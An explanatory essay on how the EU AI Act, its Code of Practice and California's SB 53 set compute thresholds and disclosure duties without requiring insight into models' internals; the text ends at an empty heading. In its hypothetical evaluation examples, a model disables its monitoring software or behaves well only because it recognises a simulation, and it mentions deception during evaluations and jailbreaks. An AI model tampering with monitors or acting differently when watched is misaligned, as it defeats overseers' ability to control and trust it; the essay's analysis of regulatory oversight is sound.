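# Why the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require testing and disclosure of frontier AI models but not an understanding of how they work inside

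## What it means to understand a model, and what these laws ask for instead

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Two laws now place special duties on the companies that build them. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

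Both laws sort developers into tiers, mainly by how much computing power they used to train their models, and put the heaviest duties on the top tier. A company in that tier has to assess its models for dangerous abilities, keep a written policy for managing severe risks, report on its assessments and notify the authorities of serious incidents. It does not have to explain how a model produces its answers, and at present it could not do so in the way that a programmer can explain a payroll system. A developer can therefore release a top-tier model in full compliance with the law even though nobody, inside or outside the company, more than partly understands how it produces its answers.

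### Why nobody can simply read the program

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, puts them through many layers of arithmetic and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Each step is simple. A unit in one layer multiplies every number it receives by a stored multiplier, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after a small adjustment such as replacing negative totals with zero. With that adjustment, a unit that receives 2 and 3 and has multipliers of 0.5 and −1 gets a total of −2 and passes on 0.

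The multipliers are the model's weights. A frontier model has billions or more of them, and they stay fixed from one conversation to the next. The numbers the units pass along are its activations, which change with every input.

No engineer chooses a model's weights. During training, the developer starts with random values, has the model predict the next fragment in an enormous amount of text, measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Repeated often enough, this produces a model that can write and reason. Later rounds of training reward some kinds of answer over others, and this is mostly when a developer gets the model to decline certain requests. SB 53 defines a weight in similar terms, as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, a copy of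 the statute in AGORA's archive of AI legislation). Its provisions on theft and tampering then treat weights as property that a company must guard.

Ordinary software is different because someone wrote the rules. *AI Interpretability, Explainability and the mechanistic reality that Compliance Frameworks miss*, a newsletter essay by stresstestingreality, gives the example of a lending program in which one line approves applicants with a credit score above 700 and another lowers the interest rate for incomes above $50,000. An auditor can read both lines and object to either. A neural network that has learned to make the same decisions contains no such lines. It blends thousands of factors, and its individual units seldom represent one thing. The essay describes a unit in an image model that responds to dog ears, fur and, for no known reason, wooden surfaces. It cites no study for that case,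 but researchers have documented such mixed units many times.

The same author concludes that many models are inherently uninterpretable, which goes too far. A developer can copy and inspect every weight and activation, so in one sense it has complete information about its model. But it lacks a description short enough for a person to follow and accurate enough to predict what the model will do. Researchers don't yet know how much of that description they can recover, and the answer has been changing.

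Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. This text is generated in the same way as the answer. The reasons in it may differ from the computation that produced the answer, even though it can look like a record of that process. The Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, allows for this. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, suggests that developers remove training data that might lead to "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces".

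Reading a model's weights directly reveals little, so developers judge their models chiefly by what the models do. In a behavioural evaluation, evaluators give a model chosen inputs or tasks and score its outputs. Nearly all of the Code's example evaluation methods are behavioural. They include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (people try to provoke the model into harmful behaviour) and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help than without it.

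### One refusal, explained in different ways

Laws, standards and press reports often use "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" as if they meant the same thing. To see how they differ, suppose a user asks a model how to make a nerve agent and the model refuses.

In these laws, transparency means that a company discloses information about its model and its safety practices. For the nerve agent request, a developer that has signed the Code would give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report lists the topics on which the developer intends the model to refuse, and it describes safeguards such as refusal training and their known limitations. It also includes the results of the relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each. In California, a large developer would publish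 a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with chemical weapons. Someone who read all of this would learn what the company wanted the model to do and how reliably it did so in tests, but not what happens inside the network between the request and the refusal.

Explainability means that a person gets understandable reasons for an output. A model that refuses a request might explain that it cannot help because the request concerns a chemical weapon. That could be enough for the user, especially if the refusal was a mistake. A chemistry teacher asking about pesticides, for example, could then rephrase the question. But the explanation is also generated text, and it can be correct about the company's policy without showing what in the computation produced the refusal.

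EU law already contains a right to reasons of this kind, though for other cases. Under *Article 86* of the AI Act, a person harmed by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems are those for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit. The duty falls on the organisation that used the system, such as a bank, and not on the developer of the underlying model. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That test is sensible for its purpose, because a rejected borrower needs to know that the bank relied on an old debt she has since repaid, and a map of the network's arithmetic would not help her.

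Technical explainability tools also often fail to show how a model works inside. Some of the best known, such as SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a result. As stresstestingreality points out, a SHAP analysis might identify salary as the most important factor in a hiring model's decision without showing how the model combined salary with the other inputs. If the analysis finds no sign of bias, an auditor may wrongly conclude that the model is unbiased.

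Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computation, and mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the actual steps of that computation. For the nerve agent request, a researcher would record the model's activations while it processed the question and look for a pattern that tracks dangerous chemistry. If the model starts to answer when she suppresses the pattern, and refuses a harmless question about baking soda when she strengthens it, she has evidence that the pattern causes the refusal.

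This matters because the same refusal can come from different mechanisms. The model may refuse because of what the compound does, or it may have learned to decline whenever certain compound names appear. In the second case, someone who describes the compound without naming it may get an answer.

Behavioural evaluators can also look for that weakness by rewording the request many times, which gives them a frequency. If a model refuses all of 1,000 requests drawn at random from some collection, a tester can say with 95% confidence that it would comply with fewer than about 3 in 1,000 requests drawn the same way (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of trials). This limit does not apply to kinds of request that were never in the collection. A correct account of the mechanism could help there, because testers could use it to predict which rewordings should make the model comply.

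### What interpretability researchers look for

In this research, a feature is a pattern of activation that corresponds to something recognisable in the model's input or response, such as French text or talk of poisons. A circuit is a group of features, with the weighted connections between them, that carries out an identifiable part of the computation, such as the path from a "poison" feature to a refusal.

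A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some fact, such as whether a request is dangerous. If a probe predicts well, the information is present in those activations, but the model may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list of learned patterns. The sum is a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where a is the activations, each d is a pattern, each f is its strength, and nearly all the f's are zero for any given input. The method helps separate concepts that single units mix together, such as the dog ears and the wood. The reconstruction is only approximate, and people or other models still have to interpret each pattern.

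The policy documents use "explainable" and "interpretable" differently from this research. JD Supra's *New NIST AI framework offers guidance on risk management and governance* sets out the definitions used by NIST, the US standards agency, in its widely used framework for managing AI risk. A system is explainable if someone can explain the mechanisms by which it operates, and interpretable if someone can explain its outputs in relation to its purpose. Researchers use the two words in nearly the opposite way. A NIST report (2021) explains NIST's usage by drawing on experimental psychology, where interpreting a result means relating it to one's goals and values.

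An earlier NIST draft came closer to the researchers' concern. Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* (2020) lists the draft's principles, one of which requires an explanation to correctly reflect the process that generated the output. To meet this standard, an explanation of the nerve agent refusal would need evidence from inside the model.

The AI Act treats explainability as part of transparency. *Transparency Obligations*, a commentary on an independent website about the Act, quotes Recital 27, which describes transparency as a matter of "appropriate traceability and explainability" along with notice to the people concerned. A reader could easily mistake this for a requirement that someone look inside the most powerful models and explain what they find.

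### Where the laws stop

Neither law requires developers to understand how their models work inside. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires developers of the top class of models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and keep the models secure. SB 53 mainly requires a published risk framework, a transparency report for each new model, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls SB 53 a disclosure law in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

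The AI Act, the Code of Practice and SB 53 do not require developers to understand a model's internal computation before releasing it. An understanding requirement would be a rule that obliges developers to produce evidence from that computation about why the model behaves as it does.

The Code does restrict release, and it does address what goes on inside a model. A signatory may go ahead with a model only after determining that the systemic risks are acceptable, and it must justify that judgement in detail to the AI Office. The justification can rest entirely on behavioural results. The Code also lists a lack of "appropriate model explainability or transparency" among the possible sources of risk, and provides for evaluators to have access to activations "as appropriate". A developer can take that source of risk into account and give evaluators that access without being able to explain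 the model's behaviour.

Other parts of the Act do mention understanding. Under *Recital 72*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, developers should design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can "understand how the AI system works". A recital explains a law's purpose but creates no duty by itself, and this one concerns the customer's working knowledge of a product. Article 53 similarly requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. A developer can learn these by testing the model, without being able to explain its internal computation.

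## How the laws decide which models carry heavier duties

Both laws measure a model's training compute, which is the total number of floating-point operations a developer uses to train it. A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. A developer knows the total roughly before training begins, because it has to reserve the chips, and can calculate it without testing the finished model. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and California at 10²⁶. California also considers the company's revenue.

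### The European line

The EU also has a lower threshold, which separates general-purpose models from narrower ones. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

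A model above 10²⁵ operations normally counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, or systemic-risk model. The EU AI Act defines this class by capability. *Article 3* defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A systemic risk is a risk specific to such capabilities. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. A danger that much weaker models already pose is therefore not a systemic risk. The Commission expects the standard to rise as models improve, so a model that matched the best in one year may be well behind them a few years later.

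*Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, sets out two ways a model can enter the class with heavier duties. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, judged with tools such as benchmarks. A model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The second is for the Commission to decide that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

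Under the Act, a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations could enter the top tier on capability alone. But when the Commission issued its guidelines, it had not set a benchmark score above which developers had to notify it. They had to do so only if they crossed the compute threshold or fell under a related rule for companies that modify someone else's model. In practice, a very capable model that took little compute to train would reach the top tier only if the Commission noticed it.

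Before the large pre-training run, in which a model learns from a huge body of general data, the developer should estimate the total compute it will use in training. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, *Article 52* of the EU AI Act gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission. The notice includes the total to two significant figures and explains the method of estimation. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep counting, because later training adds to the total. The Commission's guidelines allow an error of 30% either way, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

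In the same notice, the developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The European Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises developers to add anything else relevant to capability, such as the number of parameters (the weights and similar stored numbers), the training techniques and the tools the model will use. A developer cannot avoid the heavier duties at this stage by promising safeguards, such as refusals of dangerous requests, because the Commission treats the underlying risk as still present. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and if it accepts the argument, they end on the day the developer learns of the decision.

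Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for models that the Commission adds to the class by its own decision. Prighter's copy of *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute (or the cost, time or energy of training) and the kinds of input and output. *Recital 111*, as published by the European Commission, also mentions the number of business and individual users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and its access to tools. The Commission's guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, notes that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A developer with new reasons can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

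Companies that adapt another developer's model usually avoid these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's duties only if their changes take more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

### California's two lines

SB 53 has a simpler test. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the statute in AGORA's archive, that total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards some answers over others) or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer once it begins a training run intending to use that much compute, even if it has not finished a model.

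SB 53 then divides frontier developers by revenue. A developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and carries most of the law's duties, including publishing a risk framework. Smaller frontier developers have to publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents.

In California, the compute threshold is part of the definition, so developers cannot rebut it as they can in the EU. Officials also cannot add a model that falls below the threshold. The legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions,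 but only the legislature can change them.

### A worked example

The Commission's guidelines give a formula for compute based on hardware, C = N × L × H × U. N is the number of chips, L the length of training in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the fraction of that peak that the chip reaches on average. Suppose a company uses 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed that the guidelines assume for Nvidia's H100, and runs at 40% of it, which gives an effective 4 × 10¹⁴. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds. The total is

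20,000 × 7,776,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is six times the EU line and a little over half of California's. The company would have passed the EU line after about 15 days. It would also pass California's if it doubled the number of chips, or if it kept the original 20,000 and later spent another 55 days on reinforcement learning, because that work counts towards the same model.

| Training run | Compute | Revenue last year, with affiliates | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
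|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips, 90 days | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | Any | Presumed systemic-risk model | Outside |
| 20,000 chips, 90 days, then 55 more | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | $200 million | Presumed systemic-risk model | Frontier developer |
| 40,000 chips, 90 days | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $200 million | Presumed systemic-risk model | Frontier developer |
| 40,000 chips, 90 days | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $2 billion | Presumed systemic-risk model | Large frontier developer |

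The last two rows describe the same model. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would also fall in the last row if a group with $2 billion in revenue controlled it, because SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue too. A frontier developer whose revenue grows from $450 million to $600 million moves into that row the following January, even if its model has not changed.

Few compute figures for real models are public, because developers of closed models rarely disclose them. One of the better documented models is Llama-3-405B, which Meta released for anyone to download in 2024. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports an estimate by RTR, the Austrian regulator, that training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. For large language models of the usual design, the Commission's guidelines offer a second formula, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters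 and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in training. Llama-3-405B has 405 billion parameters, so the estimate implies about 16 trillion tokens. The model would fall in the first row of the table, inside the EU's presumption and outside SB 53. A company that fine-tuned it would need about 1.3 × 10²⁵ further operations to become a provider itself, which is more than the EU's threshold for a new model.

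### Where compute misleads

The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. It uses the measure because one number combines the size of the model (P) with the amount of training data (D), and because developers can estimate it fairly easily. The weakness is that the formula, C ≈ 6 × P × D, has no term for the quality of the data or the skill of the engineers.

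If better methods halve the compute that a given level of ability requires, a later model can match one that took 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations using only 8 × 10²⁴, and the EU presumption will not apply to it. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* makes this objection, arguing that an efficient model below the threshold could become more dangerous than an inefficient one just above it.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent", can also produce a model that is more capable than its compute count suggests. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's count includes the operations used to generate those outputs, even outputs the developer later discards, unless the resulting data is public. It does not include the compute used to train the parent. Suppose the parent took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the student takes 5 × 10²⁴, including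 the operations used to generate the parent's outputs. The student may inherit much of the parent's ability, but its count is half the EU threshold. SB 53 does not mention distillation, and a student trained from scratch in this way would also fall far below California's threshold.

Both thresholds also count only the computation used in training, although many current models do better when they spend more computation on each answer, for example by writing out a longer chain of thought. Under the EU's Code of Practice, however, developers of models already in the heavier tier should consider the computing resources available when the model runs.

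The threshold can also catch models that are no longer near the frontier. In December 2024, only a handful of companies were developing systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The independent chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had written it for about 5 to 15 providers. On the day the Commission published the Code in July 2025, they warned that estimates suggested hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and that the threshold might soon include models that were not among the most advanced.

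They proposed that the Commission raise the threshold, let developers contest the presumption quickly, look into thresholds based on capability, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. A higher threshold would release ordinary models from duties that weren't designed for them, but it would also increase the number of efficient and distilled models that the count misses. Capability thresholds would address both errors, but developers can run the necessary tests only once they have a model.

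Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds when algorithmic progress or better hardware makes this necessary. It has not yet done so, and the text as of 27 July 2026 still sets the compute threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises a report on an internal note, the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of this threshold, but work on the criteria for systemic risk had moved down the list. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

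### Tiers that developers define for themselves

Once a model is in the EU's top tier, its developer has to sort it again by what it can do. Measure 4.1 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to define tiers for each systemic risk they identify. They must base the tiers on capabilities and may add other factors, such as the model's propensities (what it tends to do). The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above any the model has reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, a signatory can use other criteria, unless the Code specifies that risk for every signatory.

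For cyberattacks, a developer might define three tiers. A model in the lowest tier can find known flaws in small programs. A model in the middle tier can break into a poorly defended company network without help, and one in the highest can do the same to a well-defended network. To make the middle tier measurable, the developer could set the threshold at success in at least half of a fixed set of simulated attacks. If the current model succeeds in a tenth of them, it has not reached the middle tier.

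In its framework, the developer has to outline the safeguards each tier would call for and estimate when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Reaching a tier does not by itself prohibit release, but the developer has to include a safety margin when it judges the risk acceptable.

In California, large frontier developers likewise have to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. SB 53 allows several tiers of thresholds but does not require a tier that the current model has not yet reached.

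Capability tiers reflect danger more directly than compute does. But the developer sets the boundaries between tiers and usually chooses the tests that decide a model's tier, so two companies could put equally capable models in different tiers. A model could also be placed in too low a tier because testers failed to draw out its full ability, a problem known as under-elicitation. The Code gives under-elicitation as an example of the uncertainty that the safety margin has to cover.

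### A trigger for size, a trigger for capability

None of these tests depends on how well anyone understands the model. Suppose two companies each train a model with 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Researchers at one have traced how its model recognises and refuses dangerous requests, and checked the account by experiment, while nobody at the other has studied how its model works inside. Both models enter the EU's top tier with the same duties. The first company cannot use its research to rebut the presumption, because only evidence about the risks a model poses before safeguards counts, and refusals are a safeguard. A poorly understood model stays out of the tier if its training compute is below the threshold and the Commission does not designate it because of its capabilities.

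There are good reasons to sort models this way. The harm these laws address comes from what a model can do, and a small model that nobody understands can usually do little harm. Recital 111 of the AI Act calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. The California department that reviews the definitions has to consider whether a company can tell before training that it will be covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. A company could not use a measure of understanding to tell before training whether it will be covered, because there is no model yet to understand, and researchers have no agreed scale for scoring understanding afterwards.

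These reasons apply less to the tiers that developers write for themselves, because by then a model exists and researchers can inspect it. The Code lets signatories add "other suitable metrics" to those tiers, so a developer could include one based on evidence from the model's activations. Understanding could also affect the safety margin, which must reflect uncertainty about the sources of risk. The Code lists a lack of explainability as a possible source, so a developer that cannot explain its model could reasonably leave a wider margin than one that can. Measure 4.1 does not require this or suggest how much wider the margin should be.

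## What the EU rules ask about a model's internals

Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report incidents and keep them secure. Evaluations must use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources". According to Recital 114, they should evaluate a model particularly before first putting it on the market, and can test it themselves or use independent testers.

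None of these duties mentions how the model works inside. Any requirement about that would have to come from the phrases "state of the art" and "including their sources", or from the more detailed documents that developers use to comply.

One of those documents is the technical file that a developer must keep for the authorities. *Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, refers to Annex XI for the file's minimum contents. Part of the annex covers all general-purpose models and requires the developer to describe the model's architecture and number of parameters, its training methods and data, and the computing power and energy it used. The developer must also state what the model is designed to optimise for and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable".

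That last phrase more plausibly refers to settings such as the number of layers than to the weights, because it belongs to an item about design specifications and choices, and nobody designs individual weights. Similarly, what the model is designed to optimise for is the objective the developer chose for training, which may not be what the model learned to pursue.

For systemic-risk models, the EU AI Act's *Annex XI* also requires the developer to describe its evaluation strategies and results in detail, including how it identified the model's limitations. Where applicable, the developer must describe its adversarial testing, any adaptations such as fine-tuning, and the system architecture, meaning how the pieces of software feed into one another. If a filter checks the user's text, passes it to the model and then checks the answer, a diagram of those three steps would satisfy the architecture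 requirement without explaining how the model works inside.

Most large developers will show that they meet Article 55 by following the Code of Practice. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. A developer that does not follow the Code has to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to its statement of objectives.

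### One model, from Framework to Model Report

In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments with more specific measures under each, followed by a glossary and four appendices. The model from the earlier example, which took 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations over 90 days, shows how these parts fit together.

The company can tell before training that the model will pass the EU threshold, so it has two weeks to notify the Commission and then four more to confirm its Framework, the written policy for managing severe risks. If it makes its estimate on the day training starts, the Framework must be ready by day 42, when the run is less than half finished. The Framework therefore describes procedures: when the company will run extra tests, which results would make a risk unacceptable, what safeguards it would add at each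 tier and who is responsible. The company could include a plan to inspect the model's internals, but the Code does not require one.

During training, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses. If it sets one for every 10²⁵ operations, this run will have six. Before release, it must do a full assessment, which starts with identifying risks. Signatories must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. They also look for others, drawing on a list of 37 possible sources of risk.

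Suppose the company is assessing the risk of loss of control. It must write at least one scenario, so it describes the model doing long programming jobs inside the company and switching off the software that monitors it. It then gives the model programming jobs in a simulated company network, and in 500 runs the model never touches the monitor. By the rule of three, the company can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of tampering is below 0.6% in runs like these. It combines that figure with other information, such as past incidents and expert interviews, to estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

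The company then compares its risk estimate, with a safety margin, to the criteria in its Framework. If the risk is too high, it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may have to restrict or withhold the model. If the risk is acceptable, it can go ahead. The company makes this decision itself, since the Code does not require the AI Office to approve a model in advance.

The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on sale. The report can arrive up to 15 business days later if the AI Office has an interim report and considers the company to be acting in good faith. Measure 7.2 requires the report to include a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and how the company made the decision. Here, the company could write that the model left the monitor alone in 500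 runs, that a second system checks its actions, and that only vetted customers can use it. It could add that the justification would fail if the model learned to tell a simulated network from a real one.

That report would be useful, but it would not explain why the model did not interfere with the monitor. The model may never have had a tendency to interfere with monitoring, or it may have had one but recognised that it was in a simulation. The Code requires the company to consider this kind of deception when it tests, but the company can release the model without evidence from its activations showing which explanation is correct.

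### The clauses that come closest

The word "interpretability" does not appear in the Code's safety chapter. "Explainability" appears once, in the list of risk sources, and "activations" and "gradients" appear once each, in a passage on evaluators' access. "Understanding" is more common, but it refers to understanding things such as a systemic risk, a model's effects or the safety of models in general, and never the computation that produces an answer. The Code's other two chapters deal with transparency and copyright. The transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) covers the general part of Annex XI and the information that developers give to companies building on their models.

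Several clauses nevertheless come near the model's internals. The table lists them with the obligation each one creates.

| Clause | Text | What a signatory has to do | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.2 | "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" | Test the model with leading methods suited to the risk | Firm on quality; the signatory chooses the methods |
| Glossary, "internal validity" | Reasoning traces "representative of the model's 'inner workings'" | Show that test results are accurate | Firm on accuracy; such traces are one example of how to show it |
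| Appendix 3.2 | "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations" | Use leading techniques against models that hide their abilities | Firm on the aim; the signatory chooses the techniques |
| Appendix 3.4 | Access to "model activations, gradients, logits", as appropriate | Give evaluators this access where the assessment needs it | Conditional |
| Measure 5.1(6) | "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" | Nothing specific | An example of a safeguard |
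| Measure 5.1(8) | "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" | Nothing specific | An example of an "emerging" safeguard |
| Measure 7.2 | "a detailed justification" | Explain to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable | Firm; the evidence can be wholly behavioural |
| Measure 7.5 | Chain-of-thought "less legible by humans" | Report developments that materially change the risk landscape | Firm on reporting; this is one example |
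| Measure 9.2(8) | "a root cause analysis" | After a serious incident, report what contributed to the model's outputs | Firm, but only to the best of the signatory's knowledge |
| Appendix 1.3.3(11) | "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" | Consider this as a possible source of risk | Firm on considering it; silent on reducing it |
| Appendix 2.1 | "sufficient visibility into the model's characteristics" | Nothing, for a model the signatory developed itself | The signatory can take it for granted |

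Among the example evaluation methods in Measure 3.2, only model organisms have much to do with internals. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a fault, such as a habit of deceiving its users, so that they can study the fault under controlled conditions. They can use it to check whether an interpretability method finds the fault, or for purely behavioural work, such as checking whether a standard set of questions exposes it.

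Appendix 3.4 is stricter than its wording suggests. The types of access it lists include activations, gradients (how much a small change in one of the model's internal numbers would alter its output) and logits (the raw scores the model gives to each possible next fragment of text). Access to activations and gradients is white-box access, which interpretability researchers need. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so "as appropriate" does not simply leave access to the company's discretion. The glossary also defines "including", which introduces the list, as marking the minimum required. An evaluation team whose method requires activations therefore has a good claim to them, subject to security precautions. But the clause covers only what an evaluation needs, so a company that plans no evaluation using activations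 has no reason to provide them.

The same standard of access applies to the independent external evaluators that a signatory must normally appoint before release. After release, Measure 3.5 entitles other outside evaluators to free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought where available. The measure does not list activations or gradients.

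Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are appropriate and robust enough against attack, and two of its eight examples could involve a model's internals. One is a quantitative guarantee about behaviour. This could be a mathematical proof, which would have to start from the weights, or a statistical bound like the 0.6% above, which evaluators could get from enough runs without looking inside the model. The other is transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning, which a company could pursue by keeping the written reasoning readable or by checking the text against the model's activations. A signatory can comply without either safeguard if its other safeguards are good enough.

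Only Measure 9.2 of the Code requires signatories to account for particular outputs. After a serious incident, the signatory must describe the outputs that led to it and "the factors that contributed to their generation, including the inputs used". Those factors could include the model's internal state. If a model sent a customer's files to a stranger, a report that described only the prompt would not explain why the prompt had that effect. But the signatory has to report only what it knows, and it can record that information is missing. Its initial report can omit the root cause, because that analysis is due in the final report, up to 60 days after the signatory has resolved the incident.

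Appendix 2.1, by contrast, lets signatories skip some of the Code's steps, such as external evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The signatory must have sufficient visibility into the reference model's characteristics, including its capabilities, its propensities and relevant details of its architecture. It may assume it has this visibility into any model it developed itself. That is reasonable for architecture, which the company designed, but a company that trained a model may still not know what the model tends to do in situations nobody has tested. The signatory must leave a wider margin for uncertainty, such as missing information about the reference model, but it never has to show that it has examined the model's characteristics.

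### A source of risk with no measure to reduce it

The Code mentions explainability only once, in its list of risk sources. Other entries in that list lead to detailed duties. One is vulnerability to theft of the model, to which Samwald and colleagues devote most of an appendix. Signatories have to register every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security, and check at least every six months who and what has access. Another is vulnerability to the removal of guardrails. Signatories have to build safeguards that withstand such attacks and test them against fine-tuning and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions.

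There is no such follow-up for a lack of explainability, beyond the general safety margin. No measure specifies how explainable a model should be, how the signatory should find out, or what it should do if the model falls short. The glossary defines neither "explainability" nor "transparency", so a company could argue that a readable chain of thought, or even good documentation, is enough.

The Code lists potential sources of risk to help identify risks, and other entries on the list also have no measure of their own, so the lack of one for explainability should not be treated as a simple oversight. Scalability, the ability to run many copies of a model quickly, is on the list, but developers want it and will not remove it. On this reading, a company may leave a source in place so long as the resulting risk is acceptable. It could respond to poor explainability with tighter access, output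 filters and more testing.

A counter-argument rests on Article 55(1)(b) of the Act, which takes precedence over the Code and requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks "including their sources". If lack of explainability is a source of a particular risk, the AI Office could argue that the developer must reduce that source directly, and that output filters deal only with its effects. However, Article 55 does not say how far a developer must reduce each source, and the Code's test is whether the risk as a whole is acceptable. The argument would be stronger if an incident could be traced to a fault that a feasible inspection of the model would have revealed, because the developer would then have failed to reduce a source it could have reduced.

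The reporting rules also give companies a mixed incentive to examine their models' internals. Signatories must include in the Model Report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. A company that trains a probe to detect deception must therefore report a worrying result, but it would have no such result to report if it never trained the probe. The AI Office could correct for this by giving credit to developers that investigate and disclose, but the Code doesn't require it to.

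### Whether "state of the art" already covers interpretability

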